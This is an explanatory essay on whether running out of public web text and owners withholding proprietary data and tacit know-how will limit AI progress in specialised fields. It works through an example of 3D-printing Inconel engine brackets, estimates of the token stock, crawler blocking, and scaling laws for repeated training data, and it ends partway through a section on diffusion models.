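# Whether public text and withheld private data limit progress toward AGI

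## What the claim says and what would show it true or false

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. The leading AI systems of 2026 are large language models, and most of their knowledge comes from public text, meaning human writing that anyone can reach on the open internet, whether or not its owner permits AI training. Some people worry that this text is running out, and others that it never contained much of what specialists know. Firms, hospitals and laboratories keep proprietary data, such as records, designs, measurements and documents that they do not publish. Their staff also have tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people use without writing it down and often could not fully put into words. Some forecasters combine the two worries and conclude that AI will stall in research, engineering design and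 other specialised work unless AI companies obtain what these organisations hold.

### One engineer's task

Suppose an engineer has to choose the settings for 3D-printing a jet-engine bracket from Inconel 718, a nickel alloy that stays strong at high temperature. The printer spreads a thin layer of metal powder, a laser melts the powder in the shape of one cross-section of the part, and this repeats a few thousand times. The engineer sets the laser's power and speed, the thickness of each layer and the distance between neighbouring laser passes. Too little energy leaves powder unmelted, a defect called lack of fusion, while too much drives a narrow pit, called a keyhole, into the metal and can leave pores.

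Anyone can look up a first guess at the print settings. *Agentic Additive Manufacturing Alloy Evaluation* (2025) repeats figures from Ghanadi and colleagues, who saw lack of fusion at laser powers of 50 to 150 watts and speeds of 700 to 1,200 millimetres per second, with layers 25 micrometres thick and passes 40 micrometres apart. Those figures come from small printed lattices, so they may not apply to an engine bracket.

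An engine maker's own files also record which settings led to cracks on which machine, what happened when the powder supplier changed, and how long each test part lasted under vibration. Firms guard this kind of knowledge, and rivals try to take it. A Chinese intelligence officer was sentenced for espionage after trying to steal the technology behind GE Aviation's composite fan module. In reporting the sentencing, the U.S. Department of Justice said no other company in the world had been able to duplicate the module.

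Engineers also know things that no file contains, such as how a melt looks when it is about to go wrong. Because this knowledge is unwritten, its importance is harder to document. *Why China has not Caught up yet* (2018) argues that advanced weapon systems have become so much more complex that they are harder to imitate, even for a state that spies and reverse-engineers. An analysis in The Washington Post drawing on the same research said that China, for example, had not yet mastered the materials and processes for jet engines, in which an imperfection of a tenth of a millimetre can cause a stall. Unwritten know-how is plausibly part of the reason, since a spy who copies a drawing does not gain the experience of the people who use it.

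### How a model comes by knowledge

Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, the first stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, a unit that is on average somewhat shorter than an English word. The training program compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make that token more likely. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Knowing something about Inconel helps the model predict the next word in a paper on Inconel, so the model picks up such knowledge as it trains. The training text leaves out whatever people never put into writing. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 conversation with Patel, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and formerly its chief scientist, described this raw material as "the whole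 world as projected by people onto text".

In reinforcement learning, the model tries a task, a verifier (any program, test or person that can tell whether the attempt succeeded) scores the result, and training shifts the model toward the attempts that scored well. As Sutskever explained to Patel, the model may take thousands of steps before it produces a solution, and the single grade at the end is the training signal for all of them. This doesn't require a solution written beforehand, but it does require a way to check the one the model produces. Checking is easy for a computer program but hard for a bracket, since a fatigue test can take days and destroys the part.

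The engineer's firm can also leave the model's parameters unchanged and supply documents at the time of use. A retrieval program searches the firm's files and copies the relevant pages into the model's input, and the model uses them to answer. Learning from material in the input takes far fewer examples than training but still has big weaknesses, according to *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI. In IFP's *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI* (2025), Trask and Strahm, who want a government programme to open up private data, stress that the owner keeps control of the documents because retrieval keeps them separate from the model. So a firm that refuses to let anyone train on its records may still have an AI system working from them on its own premises, and its refusal only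 prevents the knowledge from accumulating in a model that everyone else can use.

### Four propositions

In its strong form the claim is that specialised progress stalls until owners release what they know. That takes four propositions together:

1. AI companies have nearly used up public text.
2. Progress in specialised fields needs knowledge that public text does not contain.
3. The owners of that knowledge will not release it.
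4. AI companies cannot produce the knowledge in another way.

Someone who gives each of these four propositions a 70 percent chance, and treats them as independent, should give the strong claim only a 24 percent chance. They are not quite independent, because very expensive measurements are both kept private and hard to reproduce, so the last two propositions tend to be true together in fields that rely on such measurements. They can also be true for jet engines and false for tax law, in which case the conclusion should cover only jet engines.

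If plenty of public text remains, companies can go on improving models in the same way for a while, and some of the missing expertise may turn up in unused theses, patents and old manuals. That would delay a stall but not rule it out. The obvious check is to compare the stock of text with the size of training sets. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the usable stock at around 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Companies disclose little about the size of their training sets. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written for the European Union, OpenAI ticked the highest box on the form, "more than 10 trillion tokens", which could mean anything from about a thirtieth of that stock to all of it.

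If public text is enough for specialised work, withholding private data would do little to limit progress. The physics of melting metal is in textbooks, and a model that reasons well might work out the right printing settings from it. An experiment could settle this field by field by giving one model the same engineering problems with and without a firm's records and measuring the difference in its performance. Targeted records can teach a narrow skill. In *AdditiveLLM*, Pak and Barati Farimani (2025) further trained language models on data that pair printing settings with the resulting defects, and reached 93 percent accuracy in predicting the type of defect from the settings. Predicting the defect is an early step toward making a bracket that an airline may fly, so the experiment would have to cover the later steps too.

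Owners might also sell their knowledge, in which case progress would depend on the money and time needed to buy it. Withholding works only if nearly every owner refuses. If five firms know how to print the bracket and one of them sells, the AI company lacks only the other four firms' variations. Some trade in private data already exists. OpenAI obtained private datasets from third parties for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) reports the same for Claude Opus 5, along with commercially licensed material. Neither company names the sellers or the fields, so these disclosures don't show whether any engine maker has sold its data.

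The proposition that AI companies have no other way to get the knowledge is the one most challenged by research in the engineer's own field. *AgentAM* (Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani, 2026) fitted simple formulas to 279 simulations of a laser crossing stainless steel powder. The formulas predict the dimensions of the melted pool, which are then used to predict the type of defect. Under cross-validation, the predicted type matched the simulated one in 93.4 percent of tracks. About 40 to 50 well-spread simulations were enough to reproduce the map of good and bad settings. A language model then uses the formulas to choose settings on request. This work did not require an engine maker's data. However, it covered only single tracks in a common steel, and agreement with simulations is weaker evidence than agreement with measurements of printed metal. A whole part can also warp as it cools and crack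 in service. A printed bracket that was designed without the incumbent's data and passed the incumbent's own certification tests would disprove the proposition for engine brackets.

AI companies are trying other substitutes. OpenAI lists synthetic data (training data that a model writes) for domains where specialised data are comparatively scarce, and data it made with experienced professionals. If such substitutes work but are expensive, the claim holds only in a weaker form, in which progress in these fields continues but comes later and costs more.

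### When a shortage sets the pace

Whether a shortage stops progress or only slows it depends on whether the scarce input is a binding constraint, meaning that its shortage sets the pace of progress, so more of any other input helps much less.

Villalobos and colleagues note that, for a fixed amount of computing, a model of the standard design does best with about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Suppose a company trains a model of 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, then acquires a hundred times the computing power. The computing that training requires grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so with enough text the company would enlarge both tenfold, to 10 trillion parameters and 200 trillion tokens. If no more text exists, all the extra computing goes into parameters, and the company ends up with 100 trillion parameters and the same 20 trillion tokens,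 or one token for every five parameters. This model is still better than the old one but worse than the balanced one, and adding more computing power will help even less. In a simple model with the stock of text fixed at 300 trillion tokens, Villalobos and colleagues found that adding parameters alone improves performance by at most about as much as a hundredfold increase in computing would with balanced growth, and then the gains level off.

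Trask and Strahm compare a bigger computer cluster without more data to "a massive truck with just enough fuel for a sedan". The comparison fits pretraining alone but is too strict for AI development as a whole, because developers have some substitutes for text. Forethought judges that progress in 2025 was slower than it would have been with more good internet text, but that the overall pace kept up because of newer techniques such as reinforcement learning.

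For the bracket, the scarce input may be physical testing rather than text or chips. If a model proposes a thousand settings a day and the test rig can break only five brackets a week, a second rig would double the rate of learning, but doubling the model's speed would change almost nothing.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

Forethought uses a division, credited to Herbie Bradley, that separates three meanings of "running out of data": a shortage of quantity, quality or coverage. Quantity means more of the same kind of data, such as more encyclopedia articles or more programming exercises at a level of difficulty already in the training data. Quality is how well the data demonstrate a skill they already include, so careful step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems are worth more than sloppy ones. Coverage is the range of knowledge and skills that the data show at all. Forethought's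 examples of gaps in coverage are how to operate factory machines, and how an expert builds a financial model in a spreadsheet when the available data contain only finished spreadsheets.

In the engineer's field, another hundred papers with defect ranges for Inconel would add quantity, and more careful measurements of the same ranges would add quality. A record of how someone decided to change the laser speed after seeing a crack on an inspection image would add coverage, if no such record is public.

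The argument that text is running out concerns the quantity of data, while the argument from private expertise concerns what the data covers. Villalobos and colleagues count tokens, and they expect models to use the whole public stock between 2026 and 2032 if past trends continue. That count has almost no bearing on coverage. Suppose an engine maker holds 10,000 test reports of 5,000 tokens each. Together they contain 50 million tokens, about one part in six million of the estimated public stock, so they would do almost nothing to relieve a shortage of text. They might still contain everything a model lacks to print the bracket. Conversely, a second internet with the same gaps as the first would relieve the shortage but leave the engineer's problem unsolved.

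Gaps in training data matter less if models generalise well, meaning they can apply what they learned in one area to another, because they can then fill many gaps from related knowledge. Sutskever told Patel that current models generalise dramatically worse than people. He likened them to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours but is less useful outside competitions than a gifted student who practised for 100. If that remains true, developers will need examples of nearly every skill they want models to have, which strengthens the claim that withheld private data limits progress. Better generalisation would weaken that claim even if the data stayed private.

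### Who holds which part

The best-known statement about the quantity of data comes from Ilya Sutskever, who said at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in Vancouver in December 2024 that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". Dastin (2024) reported the talk for Reuters in *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*. Sutskever argued that computing power keeps growing but data do not, "because we have but one internet". The Decoder reported the phrase people remember, "peak data", and his comparison of training data to fossil fuel. In the transcript *Ilya在NeurIPS 2024最新演讲*, he immediately adds that the existing data will still take the field quite far. He then named agents, synthetic data and more computing when a model is used as things people were trying next, and ended by predicting superintelligence. He was therefore claiming that text is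 finite, not that nothing can replace it or that progress would stall, although people often cite the remark as a forecast of stagnation.

Jeff Bezos argues that public data does not cover some skills and fields. In CNBC's *Prometheus Co-Founders and Co-CEOs Jeff Bezos and Vik Bajaj Speak* (2026), he said that reading a thousand books on gymnastics would not make him a good gymnast, and that his engineering-AI company has to create its own data sets and gain access to others that are very hard to reach. In Axios' *Prometheus, Jeff Bezos' AI startup, is now worth $41 billion* (2026), the founders acknowledged that there is no "Internet of manufacturing data" to train on. Bezos has a commercial interest in this scarcity because he counts access to such data as part of what distinguishes the company. He is also betting that the company can overcome the scarcity by spending money.

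In their IFP essay, Trask and Strahm come closest to making the strong claim. They describe "an access problem rather than a scarcity problem", since the world has digitised vastly more data than any model has trained on. Owners hold this data back because they lose control of whatever they share. Trask and Strahm warn that without access to it, AI progress risks stagnating. They dismiss synthetic data as a compressed form of the data used to generate it. That objection partly holds for text that a model rewrites from other text, but it is much weaker for simulations and experiments, which add information from physics that nobody had to publish first.

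Forethought disagrees about the outcome and argues that data shortages will slow AI progress but not stop it. Its main reason is that AI able to do AI research could find learning methods that need no more examples than a person does. The missing data needed to learn a trade would then shrink to roughly what an apprentice sees on the job. Nobody has yet developed such a method.

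## How much public text there is and how fast it is being used

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the public web contains 300 trillion tokens of text. Their figure is the product of several estimates, starting with the number of pages in Google's index. To estimate that number, they picked 100 words, from common to rare, and measured the share of pages containing each word in a large sample of cleaned web pages. They then looked up how many results Google reports for each word. If a word appears on one page in a thousand in the sample and Google reports 250 million results, the index should hold 250 billion pages. The 100 resulting estimates varied widely, with a median of 250 billion pages and a 95 percent interval from 100 billion to 1,200 billion.

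Pages in Common Crawl, an open archive of the web that most public training datasets draw on, average about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. Multiplying the middle estimates of the number of pages and the tokens per page gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. The researchers instead ran a simulation that draws each quantity from its whole range, which gave 510 trillion, with an interval from 130 to 2,100 trillion.

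Much of that text is no use for training. The researchers assume, based on two filtering experiments by other groups, that 10 to 40 percent of web text is worth keeping once duplicates are removed. They also allow for repetition, since a model can learn more from a second or third pass over the same text, and they treat this as multiplying the stock two to five times. A fifth of 510 trillion tokens, used three times, is about 300 trillion, so the headline number represents only about 100 trillion tokens of distinct text.

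The page count is the least certain part of the estimate. For the same words, Google's website reports about half as many results as the programming interface the researchers used, so using the website's numbers would have halved the estimated stock. As a cross-check, they used large platforms' user statistics to estimate that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024. They then estimated uploads in earlier years from the number of internet users, which gave a total of 3,100 trillion tokens. This total includes text behind logins, so it is an upper limit for the searchable web.

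### What one developer kept

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has since provided a check on the quality assumption, because it details how the company filtered the training data for Beam, a model whose parameters anyone can download. The team began with 245 billion raw web pages and had 97 billion left after deleting exact copies. The English pages among these, which the team processed separately from the rest, held 111 trillion tokens. Deleting near-copies cut that to 53 trillion. Simple rules, such as limits on document length, cut it to 19.5 trillion, and classifiers trained to rate quality cut it to 9.7 trillion. The rules and classifiers together kept 18 percent of the text that remained after the team deleted near-copies, which is within the assumed range of 10 to 40 percent.

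Villalobos and colleagues apply their percentage to the full 510 trillion tokens without first removing near-copies, which made up half of Reflection's text. Google may already leave many near-copies out of its index, so the estimate should be reduced by somewhere between nothing and half.

Reflection's record also gives a rough estimate of how much usable text exists. Its 97 billion documents yielded 9.7 trillion tokens, plus 1.7 trillion in other languages. At the same yield, an index of 250 billion pages would hold about 29 trillion tokens of distinct, usable text. Training on that text three times would use roughly 90 trillion tokens, just below the published interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. This estimate leaves out books and PDFs. Reflection also filtered strictly for a single training run and could loosen its rules for a larger one. Even so, the estimate makes the lower half of the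 interval seem more likely than the upper half.

### The forecast and the training sets of 2025 and 2026

Villalobos and colleagues projected demand for text in two ways. The first extended a trend fitted to about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024, whose training sets grew 2.4-fold a year, with the largest reaching about 10 trillion tokens. The second estimated how much computing power developers were likely to have and calculated the most efficient amount of training text for it. The average of the two projections reaches the stock of public text in 2028, with an 80 percent interval from 2026 to 2032. The date is earlier if developers train small models on more text than is efficient, which many do because small models are cheaper to run. It moves to 2027 if they use five times the efficient ratio of text to parameters, and to 2025 if they use a hundred times that ratio.

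In an earlier forecast, made in 2022, the same group wrongly predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They had assumed that about half of good training data had to be books, papers and other curated writing, which limited the stock to 10 trillion tokens. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages work at least as well and that repeating text in training does little harm, which raised the estimate of usable text. Another change in what counts as usable could move the projected date again.

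Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. At the 2024 forecast's growth rate of 2.4-fold a year, training sets would reach about 36 trillion tokens in 2025 and 86 trillion in 2026. The 2025 value was almost exactly right. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) gives 36 trillion tokens for Alibaba's Qwen3, and Trask and Strahm's IFP essay gives 30 trillion for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth.

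The training dataset sizes disclosed in 2026 are far below the trend. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports 30 trillion tokens for the main phase of pretraining and 3.55 trillion for a later phase that emphasises science, mathematics and code. DeepSeek (2026) trained its larger V4 model on 33 trillion, and Beam used 23.8 trillion. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion, which would be more than 15 trillion if the text were split into tokens the way other developers do it. Open collections are about as big. Held's *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that the open research project Marin had about 23 trillion tokens after gathering 152 public datasets and removing duplicates.

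Some of these counts include text written by models. More than 8 trillion of the tokens the American start-up Arcee used for a recent model were synthetic, according to The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*. Microsoft's figure comes closest to measuring only human writing, because the company left model-written text out of pretraining and tried to remove it from the pages it collected.

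OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish exact totals for their training data, which is the bigger gap in the evidence. Researchers can estimate the totals indirectly from the computing power used in training. In mid-2026, the largest training run on record with Epoch AI, the research group behind the stock estimate, was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Under the group's formula, a run of that size does best with about 41 trillion tokens. The true number would be lower if much of the computing went into reinforcement learning, and higher if xAI trained a smaller model on more text. A secret training set of 100 trillion tokens is possible, but no disclosed information suggests that one exists.

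A company that starts from 30 trillion tokens needs tenfold growth to reach 300 trillion. If the total grows 2.4-fold a year, that takes log 10 / log 2.4, or 2.6 years. The table gives the same calculation for other growth rates and for the two ends of the interval. These calculations ignore the slow growth of the stock.

| Growth in training sets per year | Years to 100 trillion | Years to 300 trillion | Years to 1,000 trillion |
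|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (largest disclosed sets, 2024 to 2026) | 3.0 | 5.7 | 8.6 |
| 1.9-fold (low end of the 2024 estimate) | 1.9 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| 2.4-fold (middle of the 2024 estimate) | 1.4 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| 3.7-fold (a separate trend estimate from Epoch AI) | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.7 |

Counting from mid-2026, the middle estimate is that AI training will be using the full stock of public text in early 2029, with a range from late 2027 to mid-2030 depending on the size of the stock. If use grows at the slower rate in the disclosed figures, the date is 2032. Estimates of the stock differ by a factor of ten, but because use grows exponentially, this moves the date by less than three years at the middle growth rate. The date depends more on whether that growth continues.

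It may have slowed because companies moved computing power to reinforcement learning, or because they were short of good text. Reflection's data mixture gives some support to the second explanation. The team threw away most of its deduplicated web text and trained on its code and science data more than twice on average, apparently because it preferred repeating good data to adding poor data. Microsoft AI likewise found that extra tokens help little once a model has used up the unique content in its data. Companies may therefore feel the shortage gradually, as they repeat more data and gain less from each new crawl, and never reach the date when text "runs out".

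The limited supply of public text has not so far stopped models from improving at predicting text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) cites measurements that OpenAI released in November 2026 of how well its models predict unseen code before any reinforcement learning. Their predictions kept improving from GPT-4 through GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI plotted the results against dates, not data or computing, so the chart can't show how much of the gain came from more text. It also covers only code, of which developers have a great deal.

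### A million times more data

Trask and Strahm argue that data are locked away, not scarce, because the world has digitised 180 to 200 zettabytes and no known training set exceeds 180 terabytes. A zettabyte is a billion terabytes, so the ratio is about a billion, not the million in the title of the IFP essay.

Trask and Strahm do not say how much of their total is video, duplicates or machine logs. Villalobos and colleagues cite an older count of 33 zettabytes for a single year, which also has no breakdown. That count covered everything "created, captured, or replicated", so it included every backup of a file.

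Human writing can make up only a tiny share of the 180 zettabytes, though. The 3,100 trillion tokens that people have uploaded to the internet, plus the researchers' rough figures for private messages and email, come to about 5,000 trillion tokens. At 4 bytes each, that is 20 petabytes, and 180 zettabytes is nine million times as much. This total leaves out the documents that firms keep on their own servers, but even if those held a hundred times as much text as everything counted here, writing would still be only about one part in 90,000 of the 180 zettabytes.

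Bytes are a poor measure of how much a model could learn from non-text data such as video. Villalobos and colleagues treat a second of video as worth at most about 30 tokens of text, or 120 bytes. A second of high-definition video takes up about 600,000 bytes, so counting bytes overstates its value by a factor of about 5,000. By their conversion, all the video on the web is worth roughly one quadrillion tokens, about the same order of magnitude as the text.

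Machine logs can hold even less information for their size. Suppose an engine maker tests a bracket with a vibration sensor that records 50,000 readings a second at 4 bytes each. The sensor produces 17 gigabytes a day, as many bytes as 4 billion tokens of text. An engineer might sum up the day in one line saying that the bracket cracked after nine hours at a certain frequency. Modeling the vibration will take more data than that, but far less than 4 billion tokens' worth. The same is true on a larger scale in astronomy and genomics. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that these fields have about 10¹⁸ tokens of data at face value, a thousand times the stock of text, images and video, but don't count on it because it is so repetitive and noisy.

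The essay's argument about the quality of private records is better, and it doesn't depend on how many bytes they fill. Organisations use their health records, supply-chain data and sensor readings to make decisions, so they have a reason to keep this data accurate.

### Text that people write in private

Villalobos and colleagues also estimated the amount of non-public text, which is a fairer comparison than zettabytes. For social media, they multiplied the number of users by posts per user and the length of a typical post, which gave about 100 trillion tokens for Facebook, 17 trillion for Twitter and 8 trillion for Instagram. They then divided each figure by the platform's share of web traffic to estimate the total for all such platforms. These estimates ranged from 580 trillion to 3,000 trillion tokens, and the average, with Reddit as a check, was 760 trillion. For messaging, they used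 the 100 billion messages a day that Meta's apps carried in 2020, at about 4.5 tokens each, to estimate a total of more than a quadrillion tokens over the years. Email might add another 625 trillion, if one message in ten is original.

These are order-of-magnitude guesses, but they are enough to show that private text is a few times larger than public text, nowhere near a million times. Adding the closed platforms and the messages would postpone full use by only about a year and a half. It would also mean training on conversations, mostly small talk, that people believed were private and that are held by several competing companies. The researchers did not estimate the volume of reports, drawings and test records inside firms, which are what matter for the engineer's bracket.

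### Owners restrict access

The stock of public text described so far is everything a person can open in a browser, but an AI company that respects website owners' wishes can use less of it each year. Owners state their wishes in a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that each crawler (a program that downloads pages automatically) may fetch. Compliance with the file is voluntary. Owners can also forbid crawling or AI training in their terms of service.

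The Data Provenance Initiative, a collective of volunteer researchers, made the first large measurement of websites' rules on crawling. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) audited 14,000 web domains that feed three widely used open training sets, using archived copies of the sites to track how their rules had changed. Between 2023 and 2024, robots.txt files came to bar crawlers completely from about 5 percent of all tokens in C4, one of those sets, and from 28 percent of those in its most actively maintained and important sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45 percent of C4.

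Losses of that size hardly change the date when the text runs out. If use grows 2.4-fold a year, losing 5 percent of the whole stock would bring the date forward by three weeks, and losing 45 percent by eight months. The 28 percent matters more for coverage, because news sites, reference works and active forums hold much of the recent and carefully edited text, and an old copy of a news site doesn't cover this year's events.

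Blocking has since become easier. Cloudflare, whose network carries about a fifth of all websites, gave its customers a one-click block on AI crawlers in 2024, and in July 2025 it began to block them by default on newly added sites. More than a million customers had chosen the block by then. *Something changed in how AI gets fed* (Lorica, 2026) reports that site owners can increasingly set separate rules for crawlers that serve search, training and AI agents. One system, still in closed testing, quotes crawlers a price.

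OpenMined's *Why Blocking, Licensing & Pay-to-Access Are Insufficient* cites newer measurements from other groups. About 80 percent of major news publishers block AI crawlers, and 13 percent of AI crawler requests ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025. OpenMined is a non-profit building an alternative to blocking, so it has a reason to stress that blocking fails. The 2024 audit measured tokens, while these figures measure publishers and requests, so they can't show how much more public text has been restricted since then.

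Blocking crawlers does not seem to have caused a severe shortage of text yet. Microsoft's crawler obeys robots.txt, but the company still assembled enough human-written text for 30 trillion tokens of training, with some of it repeated and some bought from other firms. Sites that block crawlers today also remain in archives copied years ago, so restrictions cut off new text more than they shrink the existing stock.

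More than a third of web pages published since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 show significant signs of AI authorship, according to a Pew Research Center finding cited by Lorica. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that the indexed web would grow by up to 10 percent a year, and they left AI-written text out of their count of what internet users produce. If models write a third of new pages, the number of pages can keep rising while the supply of new human writing grows slowly or falls.

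People now write less on some sites. Stack Overflow is a public forum where programmers answer each other's questions, and its answers have long been a major source of training data for code. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) tried to separate ChatGPT's effect on the site from a decline already under way. They compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese forums, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen 25 percent relative to these forums. Both experienced users and beginners posted less, and the remaining posts scored about as well as before, so ChatGPT had not merely taken over the easy or duplicate questions.

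The loss is trivial in tokens. Stack Overflow has about 60 million questions and answers, which at perhaps 200 tokens each total 12 billion tokens, or one part in 25,000 of the estimated stock of public text. But when a software library changes, a post on a site like this has often been the first public account of what broke and how to fix it. Programmers still run into the same problems, but they now describe many of them to a chatbot, and only the company that runs it can see the exchange.

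## How far a fixed stock of text can be stretched

If new human writing arrives more slowly than computing power grows, developers have to get more out of the text they already hold. They can train on it several times, change the training so the model memorises less, or have a model rewrite the text in new forms.

### Why extra computing power is partly wasted

Researchers judge pretraining by the model's loss, which is its average error in predicting text that it did not train on. Loss falls in a regular way as the model and its training set grow. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, fitted this formula to 54 earlier training runs:

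L = 1.87 + 521 / N^0.353 + 1488 / D^0.353

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, all of them new to the model. The constant 1.87 is a floor on the loss, because nobody can fully predict the next word a person will write. The second term is the loss from too small a model, and the third is the loss from too little text.

The company in the earlier example has a model of 1 trillion parameters, 20 trillion tokens of text and a hundredfold increase in computing power. The second and third terms of the formula each start at about 0.03, so the loss starts 0.06 above the floor. Enlarging both the model and the text tenfold would reduce that excess to 0.027. If the text stays at 20 trillion tokens and all the computing goes into parameters, the excess falls only to 0.036, of which 0.03 comes from the shortage of text. These sizes are far beyond those of the training runs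 used to fit the formula, so the numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast.

The formula probably understates the problem for large models. Its third term doesn't depend on model size, N, so a shortage of text should hurt small and large models equally. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, using models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters and 100 to 400 million distinct tokens. They found that having less text hurt larger models more.

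### What another pass is worth

Muennighoff and colleagues also trained more than 400 models, with up to 8.7 billion parameters, to find out how much a model gains from seeing the same text again. They assumed that each pass is worth a fixed fraction of the pass before. Adding up the passes gives, to a close approximation, the amount of fresh text that would have had the same effect:

D′ = U + U · R\* · (1 − exp(−R / R\*))

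U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R\* is a constant that sets how fast repeats lose value. The best fit was R\* = 15.4, so each pass is worth about 6 percent less than the one before.

Training for four passes over 1 trillion distinct tokens is equivalent to training once on 3.7 trillion distinct tokens, and forty passes are equivalent to about 15 trillion. The fourth pass adds the equivalent of 0.85 trillion tokens, while the fortieth takes the same amount of computation and adds only 0.08 trillion. No number of passes can be equivalent to more than 16.4 trillion distinct tokens.

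The figure for four passes has direct support. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than one trained for a single pass on 178 billion tokens. The figure for forty passes is too optimistic. After many passes a model starts to overfit: it memorises details of its training text at the expense of patterns that hold elsewhere, and its loss on new text rises. The formula can't represent a rising loss, and Muennighoff and colleagues excluded most of the runs with rising loss from the fit.

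*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) found a lower value for repeated tokens by comparing repeated runs directly with single-pass runs of the same models. A token in a second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five passes, or after about ten for models trained on 300 tokens per parameter. The 2023 formula gives averages of 0.88 for five passes and 0.76 for ten. By the newer measure, five passes over 1 trillion tokens are worth about 3 trillion fresh tokens, compared with 4.5 trillion under the 2023 formula. But the models had at most 2 billion parameters and used none of the usual protections against overfitting, so the true value at large companies may lie between the two estimates.

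Chai and Xiong also found that code can be repeated fewer times than prose before the loss starts to rise. In a small model trained on 200 million tokens from a single source, the loss on code had risen well above its minimum by the sixteenth pass, while the loss on books had not risen. This matters because code is among the data developers most want to repeat.

Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes repetition, so multiplying it by 3.7 counts the gain from repetition twice. They read the 2023 formula as allowing up to a 15-fold gain, but capped the gain at 5-fold because reaching 15 would take a wasteful number of passes over the text.

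### Training that resists overfitting

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, replaced the fading value of repeats with an explicit penalty for overfitting. In the simplest version of their law, repeated tokens count in full toward D, but the loss also includes an extra term:

P · R · N / U

P is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per distinct token, so doubling the model's size doubles the penalty for each repeat. This version fits runs with many passes much better than the 2023 formula does, including those Muennighoff and colleagues published.

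The two laws favour different model sizes and numbers of passes. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues advised developers with limited text to add passes rather than parameters. Lovelace and colleagues tested each law's best choice on 500 million distinct tokens with equal computing budgets. The best choice was a model of 950 million parameters and seven passes under the 2023 law, and 2.2 billion parameters and three passes under a fuller version of the new law. The larger model predicted new text better, with a perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between) of 17.7 against 19.3. The laws disagreed because the 2023 paper used constants fitted to another group's runs, and the disagreement disappears when the constants come from the 2023 paper's own runs.

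Developers can also shrink the penalty with stronger weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly toward zero at each training step and makes it harder for a model to store details that appear only once. Lovelace and colleagues found that ten times the usual weight decay reduced P by about 70 percent. That setting makes a model slightly worse when there is enough text to train in one pass, which helps explain why it was not standard practice.

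Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model could get from 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited computing. With the usual settings, the loss eventually rose whether they added passes over the text or parameters. With weight decay of up to thirty times the usual strength, the loss fell steadily as the model grew. They then trained several models on the same text from different random starting points and averaged the models' predictions. This method, called ensembling, helps because each model learns somewhat different patterns. The usual method would have needed 3.75 times as much text to match an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models. The paper's headline figure of 5.17 times is an extrapolation to infinitely many models of infinite size.

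The usual method in that comparison already included repetition, so this saving would come on top of the 300 trillion tokens. If it held for the largest models, it would postpone full use of the stock by about a year and a half at 2.4-fold annual growth. The obstacle is the computing required. Each of the five models has seven parameters for every distinct token. At that ratio, 30 trillion tokens would require five models of 210 trillion parameters each, and training all five for a single pass would take nearly 400 times the computing used for Grok 4. Kim and colleagues transferred 83 percent of the gain from an ensemble of eight small models to a single small model. The single model takes less computing to run than the ensemble, but a developer still has to train the ensemble first.

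They also tested the method on mathematical text, giving a Llama model with 3 billion parameters further training on 4 billion tokens from a larger collection. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on the full collection of 73 billion tokens scored 39.2 percent. The ensemble used about one-eighteenth as much text, but part of its advantage comes from an uneven comparison, because the single model used another group's settings. Better settings and repetition alone had raised the score on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 35.8 percent.

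### Diffusion models

Diffusion language models at first seemed to stretch a fixed stock of text further. A diffusion model learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens anywhere in a passage, so each pass over the same text gives it different tokens to predict. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, trained a diffusion model of 1.7 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of Python code for the equivalent of about 150 passes. It overtook an ordinary model with matching settings.

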